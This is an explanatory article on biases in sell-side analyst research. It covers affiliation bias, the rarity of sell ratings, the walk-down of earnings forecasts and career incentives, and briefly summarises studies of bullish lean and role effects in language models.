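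They then compared recommendations and forecasts by the same analyst. A more favourable recommendation tended to go with a higher earnings forecast among unaffiliated analysts, but with a lower one among affiliated analysts. Neither pattern is quite significant at the usual 5% level (each has a p-value of about 7%), but the difference between them just is, with a t-statistic of 2.00.

The timing of rating changes is also consistent with distortion. Stanford's account of McNichols and O'Brien's study noted that analysts were slow with bad news, with a median gap of 127 days between downgrades and 98 between upgrades. Other researchers found that affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade than unaffiliated ones, and took this as evidence of misreporting. Kolasinski and Kothari objected that a sincere optimist also gives little weight to bad news. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data partly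 counter this objection. Affiliated analysts kept a strong buy in place for 91 days longer than unaffiliated analysts did, but revised their earnings forecasts at almost the same speed. An analyst who was sincerely slow to accept bad news should have been slow to change both, although companies' quarterly results put pressure on all analysts to update their forecasts.

An analyst can honestly combine a buy recommendation with a low earnings forecast, because a young company may spend heavily this year and prosper later. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that both affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' long-term growth forecasts rose with their recommendations, so some affiliated analysts may have sincerely expected a poor year followed by strong growth. It is harder to explain why unaffiliated analysts, who also wrote about recent issuers, didn't combine recommendations and earnings forecasts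 in the same way. Affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were no more accurate, so better knowledge of the year's profits isn't the reason.

By contrast, analysts whose employers would underwrite a company's shares within the next year or two were more optimistic than others in both recommendations and forecasts. This could be because companies hire banks whose analysts already like them, or because analysts talk up a company before a share sale, when higher forecasts might raise the price.

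In the final version of the paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) conclude that strategic distortion is widespread and related to analysts' incentives. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who seem to distort their views, by pairing high recommendations with low forecasts, are less accurate on the companies concerned but more likely to keep their position the following year.

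### When a client wants pessimism

In a share offering, the client always wants optimism, so it is hard to tell a compliant analyst from a sincere one. Mergers make this easier, because the client sometimes wants pessimism. The buyer (the acquirer) and the company being bought (the target) each hire a bank as adviser, and analysts at both banks may keep publishing research.

Suppose the acquirer will pay $50 in its own shares for each of the target's shares. If the acquirer's shares trade at $25, the target's shareholders get two for each of theirs, and if they trade at $20, they get two and a half. Until the companies fix this exchange ratio, the target benefits from pessimistic research about the acquirer. Afterwards, the target's shareholders benefit from optimistic research, because they are about to own the acquirer's shares.

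If the acquirer pays cash, its own share price has no effect on the terms, so it has little reason to choose an adviser whose analyst admires it. Its managers still like favourable research and can reward it with future business. Kolasinski and Kothari used this reasoning to work out when the explanations make different predictions, and they report the results in the published version of their paper (2008). All three rows of the table concern research about the acquirer.

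| Whose adviser employs the analyst | If analysts misreport to please clients | If clients choose analysts who already agree | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer's, all-cash deal | Optimism | No bias | Upgrades |
| Target's, all-share deal, before the ratio is fixed | Pessimism | Pessimism | No optimism |
| Target's, all-share deal, after the ratio is fixed | Optimism | Pessimism | Optimism |

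If a bank was hired for its analyst's existing opinion of the acquirer, that opinion should stay the same when the ratio is fixed. These analysts published optimistic reports only once optimism had become useful, which is strong evidence against the non-strategic explanation. It doesn't prove that the reports were false, because an analyst who had admired the acquirer all along could have kept quiet while praise would hurt the client and published it afterwards. Whether the reports were false or only delayed, the bank's client influenced what investors read.

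Two weaknesses make the result less decisive than the study's design suggests. The target disappears in the merger and can't hire the bank again, so the adviser's motive for helping afterwards has to be its reputation with future targets. The 2004 draft, which examined 2,555 deals completed from 1993 to 2001, also found no significant bias in forecasts and no evidence that clients were buying favourable recommendations. The draft counted a deal as cash if at least half of the payment was in cash, while the published result concerns all-cash deals. This may explain part of the change, because the acquirer's share price still matters in a mixed deal.

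### Did favourable research win business?

The strategic explanation assumes that banks expected a reward. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm looked for such a reward in 16,625 US share and bond offerings between December 1993 and June 2002 (*Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, 2003; final version published 2006).

Simply comparing analysts' enthusiasm with the deals their banks win would mislead, since a bank that has worked with a company for years is likely both to praise it and to win its next deal. The study therefore first models which companies each bank chooses to cover. It then predicts how favourable the bank's analyst will be, relative to analysts at other banks, from factors including the analyst's reputation and the fees at stake. Finally, it tests whether the predicted enthusiasm raises the bank's chance of leading the deal, after allowing for the bank's reputation,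 its past underwriting for the company and its loans to it.

Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm found no evidence that aggressive recommendations or upgrades made a bank more likely to win a company's underwriting business. By far the most important factor was the share of the company's earlier offerings that the bank had handled, followed by the bank's past lending to the company.

The detailed results depend on the method. In Ljungqvist and colleagues' July 2003 draft, aggressive recommendations seemed to reduce a bank's chance of leading a share offering and, after 1997, to improve its chance of leading a bond offering. Neither finding appears in the December version. Ljungqvist and colleagues also acknowledge contrary evidence from Cliff and Denis, who found that companies' decisions to change underwriters after a first offering were related to analysts' behaviour.

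Banks could still have believed that favourable research won business. They would have noticed that their analysts favoured the companies that hired the bank, and few would have had the data to separate the effect of the research from that of the relationship. Executives also said in surveys that an analyst's reputation mattered when they chose an underwriter. A bank could easily have concluded that its analysts should praise companies, though the executives may have meant that they wanted analysts whom investors trusted.

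They could even have been right that criticism loses business. The study measures the benefit of being more favourable than rival banks. If every bank flattered the company, none gained an advantage, but a bank that published a sell rating might still have lost the deal. Sell ratings were so rare that this would be hard to test. In the early 1990s, Morgan Stanley had a policy of making no negative comments about clients, which was designed to avoid such a loss.

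The study also covers only the banks that led each deal. A bank might have used flattering research to get a lesser role in an offering and begin the kind of relationship that wins later deals.

Ljungqvist and colleagues offer another explanation, in which weaker banks sacrificed their reputations to compete for business. Commercial banks, which could also offer companies large loans, entered underwriting during the 1990s. Less reputable investment banks responded with more aggressive research but still lost market share, while more reputable banks and analysts were more restrained. On this account, the analysts who published the more aggressive research did distort their views.

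Kolasinski and Kothari describe internal memos in which analysts admitted to recommending shares they thought were unsound in order to protect banking relationships. The memos were discovered before the banks settled with New York's attorney general. They prove that some analysts misreported their views, but they are poor evidence of how common this was, because investigators were looking for the worst cases.

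### What each design can exclude

| Design | What it can exclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts on the same company | Affiliated analysts just cover better companies | All three explanations |
| First and last ratings on a company | Analysts choose what to cover without regard to its prospects | Misreporting in the ratings they do publish |
| One analyst's recommendations and earnings forecasts | Sincere optimism about the company's profits at every horizon | Sincere optimism about the long term only |
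| Merger advisers | Clients simply hired analysts who already agreed with them | An honest opinion, published when it suited the client |
| Who won underwriting business | A large, reliable gain from being more favourable than rivals | A penalty for criticism, or a mistaken belief in the gain |

The merger results and the memos make it unlikely that affiliation bias is entirely sincere, though some of it probably is. Selective coverage may damage the consensus more than affiliation bias does, because it can affect every analyst's coverage, at any employer, and investors can't correct for it by ignoring the underwriters' analysts.

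## Why are sell recommendations so rare, and who takes ratings literally?

Sell recommendations are rare because issuing one is worse for an analyst than issuing a buy, even when the company is not a banking client. Large investors adjust for this by reading most ratings as about one grade worse than stated. Small investors mostly took ratings literally, at least in data from the 1990s.

### Buys, holds and sells since 2000

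*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006) analysed 438,000 recommendations that 463 brokers and investment banks issued on more than 12,000 companies. The data run from January 1996 to June 2003, according to the investment writer Steve LeCompte. The table's first four rows come from the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), with holds calculated as what remains after buys and sells. The last row comes from FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) and covers only the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

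| Date | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| September 2026 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% |

The share of buy ratings fell most sharply in the second half of 2002, dropping 15 percentage points, about as much as in the previous two years. A new rule took effect during those months. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, began requiring brokers to print in every research report the percentages of their ratings that were buy, hold and sell. Barber and his co-authors attribute part of the decline to the rule and some of the rest to a weaker economy and falling share prices. The size of each effect is hard to pin down because regulators were investigating the banks at the same time and many brokers were changing their rating scales.

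The change did not last, and the distribution of ratings in September 2026 is almost the same as in mid-2002, just before brokers had to publish it. The comparison is rough because the older figures include thousands of smaller companies, but the share of buy ratings has also been rising within the S&P 500. Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, put it at 59.4% in mid-June. The only higher month-end share since at least 2010 was 59.5%, at the end of May. Only 9% of ratings were sells even for makers of food and household goods, the sector that analysts liked least.

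### What a sell recommendation costs

A sell recommendation angers two groups that an analyst needs. The company's managers may phone to complain, and some used to "freeze out" analysts who criticised them. Fund managers who own the share also object, because the recommendation can push down its price. As evidence of this pressure from clients, Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite press reports and 2001 testimony by Laura Unger, then acting head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stephen McClellan, a former analyst, says in Kiplinger's *Decoding Wall Street's Ratings* that both groups "would object vociferously". This is testimony from insiders, and nobody has measured how often such complaints change a rating.

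A sell recommendation also brings in fewer trades than a buy, because it is useful mainly to clients who already own the share. If 30 of a broker's 200 fund clients own it, most of the resulting commissions would come from those 30, who would be annoyed that the recommendation had reduced the value of their holdings.

None of these reasons to avoid a sell rating depends on underwriting, so sells should be rare even at firms that do none. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, checked this with 121,130 recommendations from October 1993 to December 2002. Fewer than 5% were sell or strong sell. On a scale where 5 is a strong buy and 3 a hold, affiliated analysts averaged about 4.0, and unaffiliated analysts about 3.8. Analysts at firms that underwrote nothing between 1987 and 2002 averaged about 3.7. Something other than underwriting therefore explains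 most of the gap between the average rating and a hold. One cause may be analysts' habit of dropping coverage of a share instead of rating it a sell.

Public scrutiny made some difference. Over the whole period, analysts issued only 154 sell or strong sell ratings on companies whose shares their banks had recently underwritten. Of these, 69 came in 2002, including 22 from Morgan Stanley. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating conflicts of interest among the bank's analysts at the time.

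### When most shares are a buy

Readers learn less from a rating as it becomes more common. Suppose an analyst can perfectly rank 100 shares from 1 (worst) to 100 (best) and assigns ratings in the proportions of 2000. The best 74 shares are buys, with an average rank of 63.5. The average for all 100 shares is 50.5, so readers learn little from a buy rating. The 24 holds have an average rank of 14.5, so a hold is very bad news. In the proportions of June 2003, the average rank is 79.5 for buys, 38 for holds and 9 for sells. A hold in 2000 was therefore closer to a sell in 2003 than to a hold in 2003.

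Readers who understand the scale can correct for inflated ratings, as investors did when they treated a lead underwriter's "hold" as worse news than an unaffiliated analyst's "hold". But once readers do this, it is hard for any one analyst to return to the literal meanings. If readers take "hold" to mean "sell", an analyst who thinks a share is average would mislead them by rating it "hold", and has to rate it "buy" to be understood.

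The disclosure rule helps investors interpret ratings, because it shows how often each broker gives each one. In the study by Barber and colleagues, buy recommendations from the brokers that issued the fewest buys outperformed those from the most generous brokers by 0.5 percentage points a month. But downgrades to hold or sell were more profitable to follow when they came from the generous brokers, by 0.46 percentage points a month. Both results fit the arithmetic above, in which the rarer rating is more informative.

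Changes in a rating also help investors interpret it. McClellan tells readers that they "need a code book", in which a move from sell to neutral means a strong buy and a move from buy to hold means a very strong sell. The evidence partly supports this. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, in *Ratings Changes, Ratings Levels, and the Predictive Value of Analysts’ Recommendations*, found that among shares with the same rating, those that analysts had just upgraded earned the most and those they had just downgraded earned the least. But among shares with the same kind of change, buys and strong buys still did better than holds and sells, so an investor who looked only at the direction of the change would miss some information.

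### From five grades to three

Most brokers responded to the scrutiny of the early 2000s by changing their rating scale. The traditional scale had five grades, from strong buy to strong sell. Stulz (2020), in *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, reports that 85% of recommendations used it before the Global Settlement and fewer than 20% afterwards. Most leading banks moved to three grades.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that favourable ratings became rarer and more informative after the new rules, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common. According to a later summary of the study by Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, unfavourable ratings and recommendations overall became less informative. A sell rating is a strong signal when analysts issue it only in desperate cases, but it weakens once brokers need a respectable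 number of sells to print in their reports.

Some of the fall in buys in 2002 may have been relabelling. A broker that merges five grades into three must re-rate every share, and can turn a lukewarm "buy" into a "neutral" without anyone changing their mind about the company. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data include 20,560 recommendations for 2002, compared with 13,944 in 1999, the busiest earlier full year they report, as one would expect if brokers were re-rating whole lists at once. Three grades also leave analysts no way to distinguish their favourite buys, so many now name "top picks", which in effect restores the old strong buy.

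### Who translates the ratings

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, tested whether investors make these adjustments when they trade. According to the 2004 version of the paper, they used trades on the New York Stock Exchange and recommendations mainly from February 1994 to July 2001. They attributed trades of up to $20,000 to small, individual investors and trades above $50,000 to large, institutional ones, and left out the trades in between to reduce misclassification.

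Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the study looks at which of them was in a hurry. A trade close to the price that sellers were asking probably happened because a buyer wanted the share at once. For each company, day and type of investor, the measure is

trade imbalance = (buyer-initiated trades − seller-initiated trades) ÷ (buyer-initiated trades + seller-initiated trades)

If buyers initiated 60 small trades and sellers 40, the imbalance is 0.20. The study then subtracts the average for that company, year and type of investor, and divides by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.30, small investors' net buying is half a standard deviation above normal. The table shows how traders responded on the day of a recommendation and the next trading day.

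| Recommendation | Large traders, unaffiliated analyst | Large traders, affiliated analyst | Small traders, either analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | No extra buying | Bought |
| Buy | No significant response | No extra buying | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Sold | No response |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold | Sold |

Large traders treated each of the top three grades as about one grade lower than stated, and favourable ratings as lower still if the analyst was affiliated. Small traders followed the ratings literally. They responded about twice as strongly as large traders to an unaffiliated analyst's strong buy, and about ten times as strongly to a buy. They treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike, except that they sold more heavily after affiliated analysts' strong sells, of which there were only 27.

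Small investors took even unaffiliated analysts' ratings literally, although about 95% of all ratings were hold or better. They may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes effort, but that would not explain this. They also could have favoured brokers that never underwrite, which are easy to identify, but they showed no unusual response to those brokers' recommendations.

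Attention probably explains some of small traders' buying. In "Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?", Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small traders bought after an analyst revised an earnings forecast, whether the revision was up or down. Some small investors apparently buy whatever is in the news. But small traders did not buy after hold ratings, and they sold after sell ratings, so they must also have been reading the ratings. Large traders may have responded less to buy ratings because they had heard the news earlier, but this doesn't explain why they sold after hold ratings.

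How much investors lose by taking recommendations literally is less certain than whether they do so. Over a year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' recommendations to the letter did 17.8% worse than the market, while one that followed unaffiliated analysts did 4.5% worse. Much of that gap reflects the poor returns of companies that had recently issued shares. Among those companies alone, the affiliated portfolio returned 11.5% and the unaffiliated one 13.8%, and an investor who bought all of them without reading any research would have made 15.8%.

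These results describe the 1990s. Institutions now routinely split large orders into small ones, so trade size no longer identifies individual investors well, and repeating the test would not show whether they still take ratings literally.

### Buy in public, sell in private

Analysts publish buy ratings both on shares they like and on shares they would privately avoid, but large investors can also call an analyst and ask which are which. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for signs of such calls in China, where fund managers vote each year for "star analysts" and winning brings bonuses and promotion.

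Nobody can observe the calls, so the study measures how many of the shares a fund manager sold were ones that a given analyst was publicly recommending. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure raised by 10% the probability that the manager ranked the analyst first, whereas mere disagreement with the analyst should have lowered it. The link was stronger for managers with less skill in the industry, who need more help, and for those whose funds already did business with the analyst's broker.

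The shares' later returns fit the same account. Hirshleifer and his co-authors compared recommended shares that the analyst's voters bought with those the voters sold. The shares they bought outperformed the ones they sold by 2.47 percentage points from the second to the 40th trading day after the recommendation, and by a further 3.16 points over the next 180 trading days. The shares the voters sold still rose by 1.05% around the day of the recommendation, then lost most of that gain within 40 trading days. Hirshleifer and his co-authors think the people who bought them because of the published rating were probably individual investors.

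A manager could also vote for an analyst as thanks for something other than information. A manager who wants to sell a large holding benefits when a buy recommendation brings in buyers, even if the analyst told the manager nothing privately. In both cases, the manager gains when the published rating doesn't match the share's prospects, which gives the analyst a reason to keep publishing such ratings.

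### Language models with no client to please

Two 2026 studies of language models help test whether a lean towards buying requires a paying client. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek between February and November. Sells made up 1.8% of Claude's buy and sell calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. The figure for analysts, also excluding holds, is about 8% in FactSet's September data. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were buys at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so using three models added little to using one. A lean towards buying can evidently arise without fees, but it isn't clear that this one was a bias. Zhang had chosen the stocks, mostly technology companies,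 and unanimous buys were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose in general. Three of Zhang's own 833 calls on the same stocks were sells.

Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, tested how an assigned role affects a model's judgement. They gave twelve models 3,575 filings by large US companies and asked for a neutral score of the evidence, from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). Assigning a role, such as short seller or long-only investor, moved the score by an average of 0.20 across the four roles with the strongest effects. About 69% of the shift remained when every role read the same passages, so most of it came from interpretation rather than the choice of evidence. The study did not test whether models are too bullish when they have no role. Describing the outlook as the user's and leaving the model neutral was a partial remedy. For the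 short seller, it removed a median of 73% of the shift that remained when every role read the same passages.

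## Why do earnings forecasts start too high and end too low?

Analysts' first earnings forecasts for a year tend to be too high, while their last ones before the company reports tend to be slightly too low. Researchers call the decline in between the walk-down. Low final forecasts suit companies, because investors reward them for beating the final consensus, and they suit analysts who depend on those companies for information. The first forecasts are too high for several reasons, and a similar pattern appears even among forecasters who have no company to please.

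### A target cut to fit

Suppose a company will report a profit of $1.00 a share for the year, and the consensus moves as follows.

| Time before the announcement | Consensus | Error against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven months | $1.10 | +$0.10 |
| Seven months | $1.06 | +$0.06 |
| Three months | $1.02 | +$0.02 |
| A few days | $0.99 | −$0.01 |

The company earns $1.00 a share, which beats the final forecast of $0.99 by a cent but is 10 cents less than the $1.10 analysts first expected. If analysts had stopped cutting at $1.02, the same profit would have missed their forecast by two cents.

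Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for this pattern in forecasts for US companies from 1984 to 2001. They divided the years into five periods and measured the median forecast error in each month before the annual results. In all five periods, forecasts started too high and then fell. Until 1991, they were still too high or about right when the results came out. From 1992, they fell below the reported profit about two months before the announcement, and from 1995, three months before it. These forecasts typically ended one cent too low.

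The change came soon after executives gained new reasons to care about the share price just after results. Stock options became a much larger part of their pay. Until May 1991, executives who exercised options had to hold the shares for six months or hand over the profit, but after that they could usually sell at once. By 1997, 80% of companies also barred insiders from trading at certain times, generally in the run-up to results, which pushed sales into the days afterwards.

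If this motive matters, companies should beat forecasts more often when insiders are about to sell. Richardson and his co-authors tested this with 53,653 quarterly results. Companies met or beat the final forecast 66% of the time when their directors and officers were net sellers over the next 20 trading days, and 54% of the time otherwise.

The study also looked at quarters in which the company earned less than analysts had first forecast, because insiders might simply sell after good news that surprised everyone. Analysts had cut their forecasts far enough for the company to meet or beat them in 27% of these quarters if insiders then sold, and in 21% if they didn't. Planned share issues had a smaller effect. An issue worth 10% of the company's market value was associated with a 6% relative increase in the chance of such a cut, which is between one and two percentage points.

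These links are suggestive, but Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers told analysts. Also, insiders were net sellers in a smaller share of quarters in 1998–2001 (61%) than in 1984–88 (67%), although the average value of their sales rose. Some later tests did not find that forecasts fall further when managers are about to sell.

### The reward for beating the consensus

A manager gains from a lower target only if investors care about the target as well as the profit. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (2002), in *The rewards to meeting or beating earnings expectations*, found that they do. Suppose analysts start a quarter expecting 30 cents a share from each of two companies, and both earn 27 cents, but the final consensus is 26 cents for the first and 28 cents for the second. Over the whole quarter, shares of companies like the first, which beat the final consensus, did better than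 shares of companies like the second, which missed it.

Investors rewarded a company only somewhat less for beating a forecast when it had probably done so by guiding analysts to lower their estimates or by adjusting its accounts. This may have been reasonable, because companies that met or beat forecasts tended to perform better later, even when they had probably used one of these methods.

The reward for beating forecasts has varied over time. According to *Meeting or beating analyst expectations*, the premium for just beating the consensus disappeared after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and the premium for beating it by more shrank. Managers then relied less on flattering accounting and more on guidance. They also seem to watch how investors react. *The Effects of Investor Responses to Meeting Earnings Expectations* found that more companies met or just beat forecasts when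 the premium had been high in the previous quarter.

Companies that miss earnings forecasts still tend to lose value. MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026) reports a five-year average share-price fall of 3.1% from two days before the results to two days after. For the third quarter of 2026, the fall was only 1.1%.

### How managers and analysts lower the target

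Managers can lower the consensus by issuing guidance, which is a company's own estimate of its profit, given before it reports the actual figure. FactSet classes guidance as negative if it is below the mean analyst forecast from the day before. Over the past five years, an average of 59% of the quarterly guidance from S&P 500 companies has been negative. Richardson and his co-authors cite work by Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki in which analysts' switch to low forecasts was concentrated around company guidance.

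Analysts have reason to cooperate because managers control much of the information they need. *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management* (Ke and Yu, 2006) covers the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000 that restricted private tips to favoured analysts. Analysts who started too high and ended too low made more accurate forecasts than others and were less likely to lose their jobs. These patterns held whether or not their employers did investment banking, and were stronger at companies with heavy insider selling. The analysts' accuracy is consistent with managers giving them better information, but analysts who had better information for some other reason might also have kept their jobs.

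Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers gave their guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified, including before share offerings. This made the analysts' forecasts less accurate, but their banks were more likely to win the underwriting business. Guidance can still make a forecast more accurate when the analyst relies on it too much, so this finding is consistent with Ke and Yu's result.

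Analysts who keep their earnings forecasts low still have to tell clients about good news, and Berger, Ham and Kaplan found that they put it in the text of their reports and in their price targets. Kaplan told Washington University in St. Louis that people who see only the earnings forecast "end up with skewed information", but that this does not hurt the analyst's business. In earlier surveys, cited in the American Accounting Association's account of the study, analysts reported more pressure to lower forecasts than to raise them.

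Barth, Landsman and colleagues, in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, estimated how much this behaviour matters. Narrow beats outnumber narrow misses by 2.43 to 1, which many researchers had blamed on companies adjusting their accounts. But analysts often change a price target and recommendation while moving the earnings forecast too little in the same direction. After removing the bias that this predicts, the ratio fell to 1.49. If an even balance is 1, the share of the imbalance that comes from analysts is

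(2.43 − 1.49) ÷ (2.43 − 1) = 66%

Adjusted accounts may explain some of the rest. Companies whose analysts held back more in this way used accounting discretion less to reach the forecast, so the two methods seem to be substitutes.

### Could the walk-down be honest error?

Analysts learn more as the year goes on, but that alone would not produce a walk-down. If they started too low as often as too high, their errors would shrink while the average forecast stayed level. The difficulty of forecasting early can explain the walk-down only if it tends to push early forecasts too high.

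*Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* examined forecasts of US economic growth by professional forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve, who have strong reasons to be unbiased. Their forecasts walked down as analysts' earnings forecasts do, even when the study excluded corporate profits from the growth figures. The paper's explanation is that downturns are much harder to forecast than upturns.

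Suppose an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the tenth. A forecaster who starts each year with the most likely figure, 3%, will be right in nine years and five percentage points too high in the tenth. The first forecasts are therefore half a point too high on average, and the average forecast falls as the forecaster learns about the bad year.

Forecasts for large companies partly fit this account. FactSet found that analysts' start-of-year forecasts for S&P 500 profits were 6.2% too high on average from 2000 to 2024. Without 2001, 2008, 2009 and 2020, when recessions and other shocks made the forecasts at least 27% too high, the average was 0.9%. Leaving out only the largest overestimates makes the remaining forecasts look better than they should, but those four years clearly account for most of the average error.

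Richardson and his co-authors used medians, so a few bad years cannot explain their results as easily. The median first forecast was too high even in 1995–97, when the US economy was growing steadily, which means that most companies fell short of their early forecasts.

Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson (2016), in *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives*, argue that an analyst who would like to please managers can more easily justify a high forecast when a wide range of outcomes is plausible. They found the strongest effect on walk-downs where both the incentive to please managers and the difficulty of forecasting were high. Forecasts of revenue, which is easier to predict than profit, fell much less. But when analysts expected a company to make a loss, its revenue forecast mattered more to investors and fell much more steeply. That fits an incentive to please managers, although loss-making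 companies' revenue may also be harder to predict.

The difficulty of forecasting can explain why forecasts start high and come down to actual earnings, but not why they then fall below them, or why this began only in the 1990s. Experiments by Libby, Hunton, Tan and Seybert, with 47 and 34 analysts, also support the incentive account. LeCompte's *The Quarterly Earnings Forecast Walk-Down* reports that a good relationship with management made analysts' early forecasts more optimistic and their final ones more pessimistic.

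### Why the direction depends on the date

As of November 2026, over 88% of S&P 500 companies had reported third-quarter results, and 84% of those had beaten the consensus forecast, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026). The five-year average is 78%. If forecasts were too low as often as too high, about half of companies would beat them.

Companies have recently often beaten forecasts by more than a last-minute cut of a cent or so can explain. Over the past five years, profits have been 7.5% above forecasts on average, though the margin for the third quarter of 2026 was only 2.7%. Some of those profits must have surprised analysts.

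Forecasts for 2026 have also risen when they would normally have fallen. Analysts have cut their forecasts for the S&P 500's quarterly profit by an average of 4.2% during the quarter over the past twenty years, and by 2.2% over the past five. But from early December 2025 to the end of August 2026, they raised their forecast of its 2026 profit by 17%, from $309 to $361 a share. Even so, 87% of companies beat the consensus in the second quarter. So final forecasts can be too low even in a year when the early ones were too low as well. Analysts may have been slow to include good news, as Berger, Ham and Kaplan found, or may not have expected profits to grow so fast.

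Early in the year, a company wants a high forecast because it gives investors a reason to buy the shares. In the last few weeks before the results, the company wants a low forecast because investors will judge the results against it. An analyst who wants to please the managers would therefore be too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later.

Researchers can miss this bias if they average forecasts made at different times. In the example at the start, the four errors average more than 4 cents on the high side, but the last two average only half a cent. Averaging may also have hidden the bias in Lin and McNichols' study, where lead underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts made almost identical forecasts of current-year earnings. If the underwriters' analysts were more optimistic early in the year and more pessimistic shortly before the results, the two differences could have cancelled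 out. Long-term growth forecasts don't have this problem, because companies don't report against them a few weeks later and so have little reason to want them lower.

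## Are analysts rewarded for being optimistic or for being accurate?

Employers reward both, but in different ways. In US data from 1983 to 2000, accurate analysts and optimistic analysts were each more likely than their peers to move to a prestigious broker. Pay records from two large banks show no bonus for accurate earnings forecasts, but higher pay for analysts who were popular with large investors or who covered companies that brought the bank underwriting fees.

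### Moves to better and worse brokers

Hong and Kubik (2003) could not observe analysts' pay, so in *Analyzing the Analysts* they studied job moves. They followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokers. Each year they classed the ten or so brokers with the most winners in *Institutional Investor*'s poll as high-status and the rest as low-status. The high-status brokers together employed about 23% of analysts. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 2.7% of those at low-status brokers moved to a high-status one in a typical year, and 7.8% of those at high-status brokers moved to a low-status one.

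To score accuracy, Hong and Kubik took each analyst's last forecast of a company's annual profit between 1 January and 1 July. They ranked it against other analysts' forecasts for the same company, with the smallest error first:

accuracy score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

If eight analysts cover a company, the best scores 100 and the worst 0. Three analysts who tie for second, third and fourth place each get a rank of 3 and a score of 71.4. The optimism score is the share of an analyst's forecasts that are above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. Both scores are averages over all the companies an analyst covered in three years.

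The table shows how the highest and lowest scores changed an analyst's chances, after adjusting for experience, employer and the companies covered. The optimism rows are also adjusted for accuracy.

| Analyst's score | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower (not significant) |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% higher | 38% lower |
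| Least optimistic tenth | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The 90% increase starts from a low base. The yearly chance of moving up rises from 2.7% to about 5%, and the difference is only just statistically significant (t = 2.03). The study therefore can't show that optimism matters more than accuracy. Analysts who went above the consensus also tended to be less accurate, because the consensus was usually too high already.

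These forecasts date from the first half of the year, when companies like high forecasts, so the results fit Ke and Yu's finding that a walk-down, from high early forecasts to lower later ones, helped analysts keep their jobs.

Analysts' job moves depended little on the absolute size of their forecast errors and more on how those errors compared with other analysts' errors. This gives analysts a reason to stay near the consensus, because being badly wrong along with everyone else puts their jobs at little risk. The reason is stronger for newcomers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. If the consensus is too optimistic, inexperienced analysts therefore take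 a greater risk than experienced ones by issuing a much lower forecast.

### Clients' shares and the boom of the late 1990s

Hong and Kubik also looked at analysts who covered companies that their own broker had recently taken public. Such companies made up only about 3% of the average analyst's list. For an analyst who covered none, being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by about six percentage points. That increase shrank by about two points for every additional 5% of the list made up of such companies. Optimism also reduced the chance of moving down by about three more points for each additional 5%. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, but they suggest that brokers were more forgiving of errors about their own clients.

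Accuracy also seems to have mattered less during the stock market boom. Being in the least accurate tenth made analysts 8.1 percentage points more likely to move down before 1996, and 4.6 points more likely from 1996 to 2000. Being in the most optimistic tenth made them about two points less likely to move down in the earlier period and more than four points less likely in the later one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

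Most of the analysts who moved up came from brokers that did little underwriting. Hong and Kubik conclude that the market rewarded analysts for promoting shares in general, since optimism also brings in trading commissions. But the brokers that hired these analysts did a lot of underwriting, and may have wanted optimists for that reason.

### What two banks paid for

*What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses a leading Wall Street bank's pay records from 1988 to 2005. In 2005 dollars, median analyst pay rose from about $398,000 in 1994 to $1.15 million in 2001, then fell to about $648,000 in 2005. Bonuses accounted for nearly all of the change.

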